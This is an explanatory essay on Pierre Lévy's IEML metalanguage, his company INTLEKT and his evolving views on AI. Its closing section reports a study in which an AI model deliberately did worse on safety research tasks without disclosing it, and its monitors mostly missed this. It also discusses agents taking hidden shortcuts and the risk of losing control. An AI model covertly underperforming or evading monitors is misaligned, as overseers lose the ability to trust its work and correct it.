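INTLEKT credits IEML with "the semantic expressive power of a natural language" and the syntax of a regular language. With that expressive power, anything a person can say in French or English should have an IEML translation, including stories, questions, causal explanations and remarks about IEML itself. This is plausible because IEML sentences can define new concepts and be nested in other sentences. Lévy supports the claim with short examples, but a translated novel or medical textbook would be much better evidence.

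"Regular" is a technical term from Noam Chomsky's classification of formal languages. A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise by reading from left to right. IEML words qualify because their length is limited. IEML sentences, however, are written in parentheses and can contain other sentences, which can contain others in turn, and INTLEKT gives no maximum depth. A machine with fixed memory cannot match parentheses nested to unlimited depth, so unless the grammar has a limit somewhere, its sentences are not regular in Chomsky's sense. This matters little in practice, because programming languages also nest expressions and computers read them without trouble.

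Lévy also describes the words as forming a non-commutative ring, an algebraic structure with addition and multiplication in which the order of multiplication matters. In the 2022 keynote he said that this had been proved for words but was "still a conjecture" for sentences, while the page on sentences presents it as fact. Even for words, "ring" seems too strong, because a ring needs a way to undo addition and IEML's addition merges two sets. "Semiring" would be closer. The algebra cannot show whether Lévy chose good words.

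### From *The Semantic Sphere* to IEML_GPT

After the nine-cell grid and *L'Idéographie dynamique*, Lévy developed most of IEML under his Ottawa chair. The version in *IEML* (Lévy, 2006) already had primitives, phrases and graphs. According to INTLEKT's *History*, Michel Biezunski and Steve Newcomb, who invented the Topic Maps indexing standard, programmed the first parser, which checks expressions against the grammar and recovers their structure. A stable version came out in 2009.

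*The Semantic Sphere 1* (Lévy, 2011) presents IEML as the next step in a history of addressing systems. Early computers gave addresses to bits in memory, the internet gave them to machines, and the Web gave them to pages of data. IEML would give them to ideas, and the "semantic sphere" is the resulting system of coordinates. The book has three chapters on IEML, about seventy pages, but the semiotician Yair Neuman complained in a mostly friendly review, *Technology is becoming a Hypercortext* (2013), that it justified the language without giving its details, which Lévy was saving for a second volume. Neuman wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether IEML would meet such great expectations. A formal grammar followed in 2015, written with the help of the engineer Andrew Roczniak.

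The 2022 paper added a design for a whole AI system. Neural networks would turn text, images and sound into IEML categories, a knowledge base would store them and reason about them, and more networks would turn the results into text, pictures or commands to robots. If the knowledge base revealed errors, its engineers and the people labelling the training data would correct them together. Lévy calls this design neuro-semantic. It belongs to a wider family of neuro-symbolic designs, which Belle and Marcus consider the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning. They argue for the family as a whole, and such a design could use a formal language other than IEML.

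In the keynote that year Lévy announced that construction of the language was "finished". His essay *Towards Reasonable Agents* (INTLEKT, 2023) gives a different impression. He published it the day after OpenAI launched a tool for building custom versions of ChatGPT, which he planned to use to build IEML_GPT. He wanted to add the ability to handle symbols to a neural model, and compared this to the moment in human evolution when brains became capable of language. An agent would count as reasonable if it could read and write IEML, had a model of its users' practical situation, and could exchange such models with other agents.

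Most of the essay is a list of remaining tasks. Lévy still had to write the propositions that define the dictionary's words and relate them to one another, such as "A mountain is bigger than a hill". According to INTLEKT's page on words, their meaning comes from a network of such relations, not from translation into another language. Without these definitions, a word's meaning depended on its place in a table and its French and English translations. An ontology editor would come after the dictionary, followed by automatic labelling of data.

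"Graft" is also too strong a word for the plan. A custom GPT can look words up in a dictionary file, but the file does not change the underlying neural network. In the 2024 talk, Lévy reported no results from IEML_GPT and said only that neural models "could" translate natural language into IEML.

### INTLEKT Metadata

Lévy and the engineer Louis van Beurden founded INTLEKT Metadata in Montréal in November 2020, and Lévy transferred his rights in IEML to it. According to the company's history, he recovered these rights after leaving the University of Ottawa in 2014, but this conflicts with the later dates in his CV.

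INTLEKT's business plan, *Or how to move from a metadata language to a culture* (2021), says that IEML had cost a million dollars to develop in the university and asks investors for about US$250,000 to turn a prototype editor into a professional one. The company would maintain the editor, build knowledge bases for paying clients and open a marketplace for data labelled in IEML. A non-profit foundation would look after the language, which Lévy hoped would be an open standard by around 2025.

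The plan sensibly limits IEML's market to fields with no settled model or several competing ones, such as public health, smart cities and collaborative learning. It excludes mathematics, physics and biology, which have their own formal languages, museums and libraries, which have to follow professional standards, and online shops, where machine learning already works. It also acknowledges that INTLEKT first "must demonstrate the effectiveness of IEML through several real-world use cases".

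Anyone can read the grammar online, and INTLEKT's *Reading Instructions for Tables* explains how to open the dictionary without an account. The last version of the editor dates from 2022. The company also released code under an open-source licence. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, lists a Python repository that was last changed in March 2021 and has 55 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and seven copies by other developers. The 2022 editor's parser is written in another programming language, so newer code may exist elsewhere.

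### Objections and replies

Like any such set, Lévy's six primitives reflect a particular view of the world. He links the virtual with heaven, mind, government and the male principle yang, and the actual with earth, matter, society and the female yin. His word for "economic good" contains a theory of economic history that many economists would reject. He defends the primitives partly by their age, tracing sign, being and thing to Aristotle and medieval logic. He gives a better defence in a passage reproduced on Linguifex, a wiki about invented languages, where he grants that he could have chosen other primitives and says that languages "cannot not be conventional". English is not neutral either, yet people use it to defend every possible theory. The business plan likewise describes IEML as a language in which users can write any ontology, not an ontology itself.

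The freedom to define concepts addresses the charge of bias better than it addresses the problem IEML is supposed to solve, because it brings back some of the incompatibility that a common dictionary was meant to remove. Suppose one clinic defines burnout in IEML as exhaustion caused by work, and another defines it as a mood disorder. A program could usefully compare the two definitions and show exactly where they differ, but it could not tell whether the clinics mean the same condition.

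Encoding also takes work. Lévy criticises symbolic AI for consuming so much expert labour, but IEML also requires experts to learn a new grammar. He replies that IEML saves more time than it takes, because functions create categories in bulk and users can share what they make, but he gives no measurements. The 2022 paper says that "the learning curve is short" and suggests using the editor in schools, but a year later Lévy wrote that the editor "is not easy to use".

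The history of universal languages is discouraging. In 1668 the English bishop John Wilkins published a language in which the letters of a word gave the thing's place in a huge classification, much as k.i.- gives a place in a table. *La langue philosophique de John Wilkins (1614-1672)*, by Sorlin, calls Wilkins both the peak and the end of the seventeenth-century movement for such languages. Leibniz, whom Lévy counts among his predecessors, never completed his own version. IEML improves on these projects by letting users build new concepts freely and giving them software to search its tables, whereas Wilkins's readers had to learn his. But computers don't remove the main reason people ignore universal languages, which is that each user gains little until many others have joined.

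Language models pose the hardest problem for IEML. Given the two databases with their different carers and a few sample records, a current model can usually work out the difference and propose a correct match without a common language. Lévy answers that explicit models are more transparent and easier to check, and that neural networks could do the encoding, so ordinary users never need to see IEML. Transparency is a good reason to want some explicit record. But to translate ordinary language into IEML reliably, a network must first work out which meaning the writer intended. If it can do that, machines can handle ambiguity, and the argument for a special language loses one of its premises. Otherwise, the IEML translation will be wrong, and a parser won't detect the error because it checks the sentence's grammar, not whether it matches the writer's meaning.

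### Tests and users

No independent test of IEML appears to have been published, and no organisation outside Lévy's circle appears to use it in daily work. INTLEKT names no customer for it in its material. The mental-health ontology is Lévy's own, and an article on global medical communication is a proposal. Outside interest has mostly been commentary. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes found the idea "super-interesting but also super-difficult", and a student thesis, *Langage naturel et automatisation de la pensée*, examines the philosophy of the 2011 book.

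The target date of 2025 has passed, and INTLEKT still says that IEML "could become" a common system of coordinates for the internet. Lévy says that in IEML a concept has only one expression. An inexpensive first test of this claim could have two people who know the language encode the same fifty database fields independently, then count how often they agree.

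## His views on artificial intelligence

Lévy holds that AI extends human collective intelligence and is not a mind of its own. He formed this view while working on expert systems and now applies it to language models. During his Ottawa years, he called collective intelligence "the opposite of artificial intelligence" in VICE's *How the Internet's Collective Human Intelligence Could Outsmart AI*. He now treats AI as one form of collective intelligence.

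### From specialists to crowds

Lévy recalls in INTLEKT's June 2025 interview that the expert systems of the 1980s spread practical know-how through an organisation, and that their main effect was to increase the collective intelligence of the people who used them. He bases this on several projects he observed and described in a 1991 article and a 1992 book. To build such a system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists at length and turned what they said, mostly stories and typical cases, into rules that a computer could run. For example, if only one mechanic in a factory could tell from the noise why a pump was failing, writing the mechanic's reasoning down as rules would let the night shift diagnose the pump too.

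Lévy describes language models as a far larger version of the arrangement between a specialist and a knowledge engineer. The crowds who write online replace the specialist, and the neural network replaces the engineer by extracting patterns that no programmer could have spelled out. He has changed his mind since 2022, when he wrote that software might automate the experts' reasoning but not the knowledge engineer's work.

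In *Human Intelligence, the Secret of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Lévy asks how a program that calculates the probability of the next word can produce text that makes sense. His example is the sentence "I paint the small room blue." A reader works out the grammar, understands "blue" by contrast with other colours and "small" by contrast with "big", and imagines a speaker and a room. The machine has only strings of symbols, but people wrote those strings to express something, so grammar, contrasts between words and habits of conversation leave regular patterns in them. With enough text and computing power, a network can capture these patterns and generate new strings that a reader finds meaningful. Lévy attributes the apparent reasoning of language models to the dialogues and demonstrations in their training data.

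Lévy's view explains well why models depend on people, including the workers who sort data and correct answers, but it doesn't rule out that a network contains something like concepts. A network may need to represent something about rooms and paint to predict what people write about them.

Lévy has been inconsistent about whether AI can form concepts. In the June interview he said that models were "correctly conceptualizing" forms that were new to them, but in the November essay he lists the ability to conceptualise among the things AI lacks. He may simply have chosen the wrong word in June, since he had published almost the same sentence in 2023 with "categorizing" in its place. The November position is also hard to reconcile with his view of animals. He credits them with concepts because they sort what they meet into prey, predators and mates, and act accordingly. A model that sorts unfamiliar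 images and responds suitably seems to meet the same standard. He could answer that concepts require consciousness, but he would have to argue for that.

### The criticisms of 2022

INTLEKT published Lévy's paper on IEML in January 2022, and *Matrizes* published it in Portuguese a few months later. In the journal version, Lévy wrote that progress in neural AI seemed to have stopped in recent years, because even small improvements now took vastly more data and computing power. Drawing on critics such as Judea Pearl and Gary Marcus, he argued that such systems could not tell cause from effect, explain their results, generalise beyond their training data or understand what they wrote, and that they seemed unable to combine knowledge from different fields.

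OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Lévy then revised the web version on INTLEKT's site and removed the passage about stalled progress. In its place he praises the "amazing quality" of generated text and images, but says that ChatGPT does not really understand what it is told. He cites its mistakes in elementary arithmetic and doubts that more data, connections and computing power can fix the underlying problem. Most of the original list is still there, so people who read only the web version will not see how badly he had misjudged the pace of progress.

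Lévy's claim that progress had stopped was wrong within a year. His claim that machine learning could not extrapolate, and that its learning was "narrowly circumscribed" by examples, has also failed. By 2026 AI systems were proving mathematical statements that had been open problems for years, so the proofs could not have been among their training examples. He was also wrong about combining fields, and by 2025 he himself was describing large general models as a kind of public infrastructure that others can specialise at little cost.

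Lévy's claim about causes was too strong. A model that repairs a program by changing one line, running it again and checking the result is separating causes from coincidences, at least in practice. Whether it has a causal model in Pearl's sense is still arguable. Lévy's criticism about explanation has held up best, because a model can give reasons for its answer that do not match the computation that produced it.

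In *Matrizes*, Lévy compared a neural network to "the brain of a mechanical parrot", in the words of the English version. The comparison no longer fits what models can do, but a critic can still say that they do it without understanding. *Beyond Artificial Intelligence: How Algorithms Communicate without Understanding*, an essay in media theory, recommends studying what people and machines each contribute to communication instead of ranking their intelligence. Lévy moved in this direction in 2026, when he proposed leaving the question of machine consciousness open.

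### Reading, writing and memory

Lévy gave his most direct advice on using AI in October 2025, to graduate students in Porto Alegre, Brazil. In the published speech, *Humanism and artificial intelligence*, he says AI should never replace reading. It can supply explanations, references and commentary, but a person who stops reading gives up on understanding. He also says AI should not replace writing, except for administrative tasks, though it may organise notes, edit a text or work on the bibliography. He seems to follow this rule himself, since at the end of an August 2026 essay he thanks the AI that advised him to shorten it.

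He also defends memorising things, even though "everything" is on the internet. He argues that knowing a subject helps people ask better questions, notice what is missing from an answer and catch invented facts, and that without this knowledge they will be "manipulated and misled by language models". He repeated the warning in *Learning in collective intelligence with artificial intelligence* (2026). This dependence on prior knowledge creates a difficulty for teachers, because students do not yet know the subject, so they most need help and are least able to check it.

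Lévy also says in the speech that AI represents tradition best when people ask it about works that scholars have edited, translated and discussed for centuries, such as Homer or the Bible. The more recent the subject, he thinks, the more the model repeats current opinion. This is plausible, but a large body of commentary can also contain old mistakes that scholars have repeated, and Lévy offers no test of his claim.

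In *Collective Intelligence and AI* (2026), written for a symposium on secondary education in Quebec, he turns the advice into classroom exercises. Teams compete to find the most factual errors in an AI-generated essay. A chatbot plays devil's advocate in a debate, or drafts a text that the group then criticises and corrects. Because AI can now produce finished homework, he wants teachers to grade how students question the machine, detect its errors and improve on its suggestions. The error hunt is a good exercise, but it gets harder to run as models make fewer mistakes. He says tools that answer only from documents the teacher supplies avoid hallucinations, but a model can still misread a document or add something that isn't in it.

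### Responsibility for data

Lévy thinks public debate on AI ethics, which deals mainly with the companies that build models, neglects the people who produce the data, now almost everyone. In *AI is at the Heart of the New Communication Ecosystem* (2025), he describes a circuit in which people create information, the information trains models, and the models help people create more. A blog post may therefore affect the answers a model gives strangers years later. He assigns more responsibility to journalists, teachers and researchers because, he argues, models give their work more weight.

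His main example is the Pravda network, a pro-Russian operation of more than 150 websites that publishes about 3.6 million articles a year, nearly all produced and translated automatically. Few people read the sites. Lévy says their purpose is to feed AI models, and that the main models repeat or confirm much of the sites' content. But a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false article without having trained on it. A company can quickly stop its chatbot from citing a site, while removing what a model learned in training is much harder. Lévy also writes that repetition works "perfectly" in machine learning, but developers filter the data and remove duplicates before training.

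As a second example, he says that Islamists and supporters of Hamas have taken over several Wikipedia articles. His listed sources include opinion pieces and advocacy groups, so the claim may be unreliable. If he is right, it weakens his own case for collective intelligence, for which Wikipedia is the standard example of success.

Shared responsibility for data is a sensible rule of conduct but a weak way to improve models. One careful blogger hardly affects a model, while a network publishing millions of articles might, and so does a company's decision about which sources to include. Companies also control most of the sources of bias that Lévy named in the June 2025 interview, which were the algorithms, the training data, the corrections that companies make using human ratings, and the user's instructions.

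Lévy also criticises platforms built on engagement. He had already condemned their addictive design, and in the interview he warns of a "psychopolitics" that steers people through marketing research, personal data and game-like rewards. He describes users who value themselves only by their likes, and others who withdraw into a single obsession. He thinks it would be reductive to blame social media alone for young people's poor mental health, and points out that he was lonely as a student in Paris in 1975. But he also says that intense engagement "inevitably leads to depression" if it lasts too long, a much stronger claim for which he gives no evidence. His remedy is mostly for teachers to warn students and train their judgement, which leaves the platforms' design unchanged. By November 2025 he was describing millions of people as addicted to talking with a machine that serves as friend or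 therapist.

### The hermeneutical cross

Lévy's most ambitious essay on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Condition* (May 2026), is about what happens to the person when machines process symbols. It begins with a diagram he calls the "hermeneutical cross", after hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation.

The horizontal line of the cross joins the texts and observations available to people with the ideas they use to interpret them. The vertical line joins a person's life with what Lévy calls transcendence, something larger that the person depends on but no individual can grasp. Lévy puts a mediator where the lines meet to make both connections, because he thinks an interpretation is valid only if it helps with the problem of how to live. For example, a medieval Christian read the Bible in the light of the creed. The mediator was Christ, who, as the word of God, guaranteed the reading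 and connected the reader with God.

Lévy then describes three periods, or "regimes", each of which adds to the earlier ones without abolishing them.

| Regime | What people interpret | Ideas they use | What exceeds them | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript | Sacred and classical texts, nature | Creeds and ancient wisdom | The divine | The divine word |
| Print | Large libraries, newspapers | Science, History, Nation, Liberty, Equality | Nature and human history | Human reason |
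| Digital | Humanity's digital memory | No fixed set | The "collective person" | Personalised AI |

The collective person consists of the world's digital memory, the human population and the "technocosm", Lévy's word for all connected machines, buildings, vehicles and sensors. It is finite and entirely of this world, but nobody could take in all of it in a lifetime. Despite the name, he does not credit it with a consciousness of its own.

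Lévy calls the personalised AI an "artificial person". Someone who has used the same model for a year has given it documents, standing instructions and a long history of conversations, so it no longer answers them as it would a stranger. He uses the word "person" because the model gives access to collective memory, takes part in dialogue as an "I" and a "you", and remembers the user. He sees a benefit in this memory, because the user could ask how their opinions on a subject had changed over the year and where they had gone wrong, which would be a new way to examine their own thinking.

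Lévy means less by "person" than the word suggests. He calls the artificial person "a function without inner existence" and compares it to legal persons, which exist without consciousness. The comparison is awkward because a company is a legal person in that the law lets it own property and holds it liable for what it does, and Lévy gives the artificial person neither property nor liability.

The larger problem is who controls the mediator. Lévy recalls that Christianity opened up an inner life of faith, which gave rulers something new to police and eventually led to the Inquisition. A company that stores years of a user's private thoughts is in a similar position to those rulers. He names surveillance, crime and propaganda as obvious threats, but says that cultural dangers such as endless repetition and herd thinking may be more serious because people notice them less.

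He proposes judging interpretations by whether they are creative, open up further work and sustain the population that lives with them, a judgement that may take generations. He adds that an interpretation in the digital regime is valid because it nourishes people, not because it is true. A false story could meet this standard, since it can be original, inspire imitators and hold a community together for centuries. The standard is therefore hard to reconcile with his complaint that the Pravda network spreads falsehoods and his advice that students check facts today.

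In his August 2026 essay *Reading the Present*, Lévy sees AI as the latest stage of an "electrification of symbols" that began about 125 years ago and ran through talking pictures, radio, television and the Web. Printing took five centuries to produce its full effects, so he expects most of the consequences of the electric age are still to come. This long view helps put news about the latest model in perspective, but it is less helpful for deciding what to allow an AI system to do this year.

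### Tools, agents and control

In the October 2025 speech, Lévy said that AI "is still only a tool". Ten months later, in *Reading the Present*, he wrote that AI offers everyone "autonomous software agents", among other things, and he expected robotic agents to share control of the technocosm. He does not explain how he reconciles these views.

An ordinary tool does nothing until someone uses it, whereas an AI agent receives a goal and chooses its own steps. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database overnight. The agent may write and run dozens of small programs without anyone at the company choosing or reading each one. Lévy could fairly say that the agent's skill comes from code that people wrote, but the company cannot tell from that what the agent will do with its skill.

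A result about the agents' conduct is harder for Lévy to explain if AI is a tool, since a tool does not work less well because of what it is used to make. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company's model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was framed as improving AI capabilities. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference.

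Lévy comes closest to answering this objection in the May essay. He doubts that the artificial person has an inner life or a will of its own, and says that everything it does results from the model, the electronic equipment around it and the user's prompts. He may well be right about all of this, but the objection still stands, because a system with no inner life, built entirely from human writing, can still take steps that nobody chose and that its users cannot see. This also undermines his view, in the June 2025 interview, that users are the main responsible parties "as with any technique", since they can hardly be held responsible for a shortcut that an agent has hidden from them.

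Lévy does not appear to have written about loss of control over AI as a separate problem. In 2023 he called the risk of technology becoming autonomous an optical illusion, because there are always people and their social relations behind the machine. In *Reading the Present* he rejects interpreting history as a promise of salvation or a threat of apocalypse, but he is criticizing totalitarian movements there, not people who worry about AI. Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), by contrast, treat the growing cognitive power of machines as a danger to humanity's existence. They are concerned with an intelligence far beyond the human level, and Lévy's observation that AI comes from human culture doesn't show that people could control such an intelligence.

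He has said slightly more about regulation and power. He thinks legal control of AI is "probably necessary" but difficult, because the systems are so complex and opaque. In the November 2025 essay he says that two digital oligarchies, one American and one Chinese, share the computing power behind AI, and that this concentration "rightly raises concerns". He proposes no rule or institution to limit it. In 2026 he asks users for precise language, perseverance and critical thinking, which would help them get better answers from a model but would give them no say in how its owner trains it.
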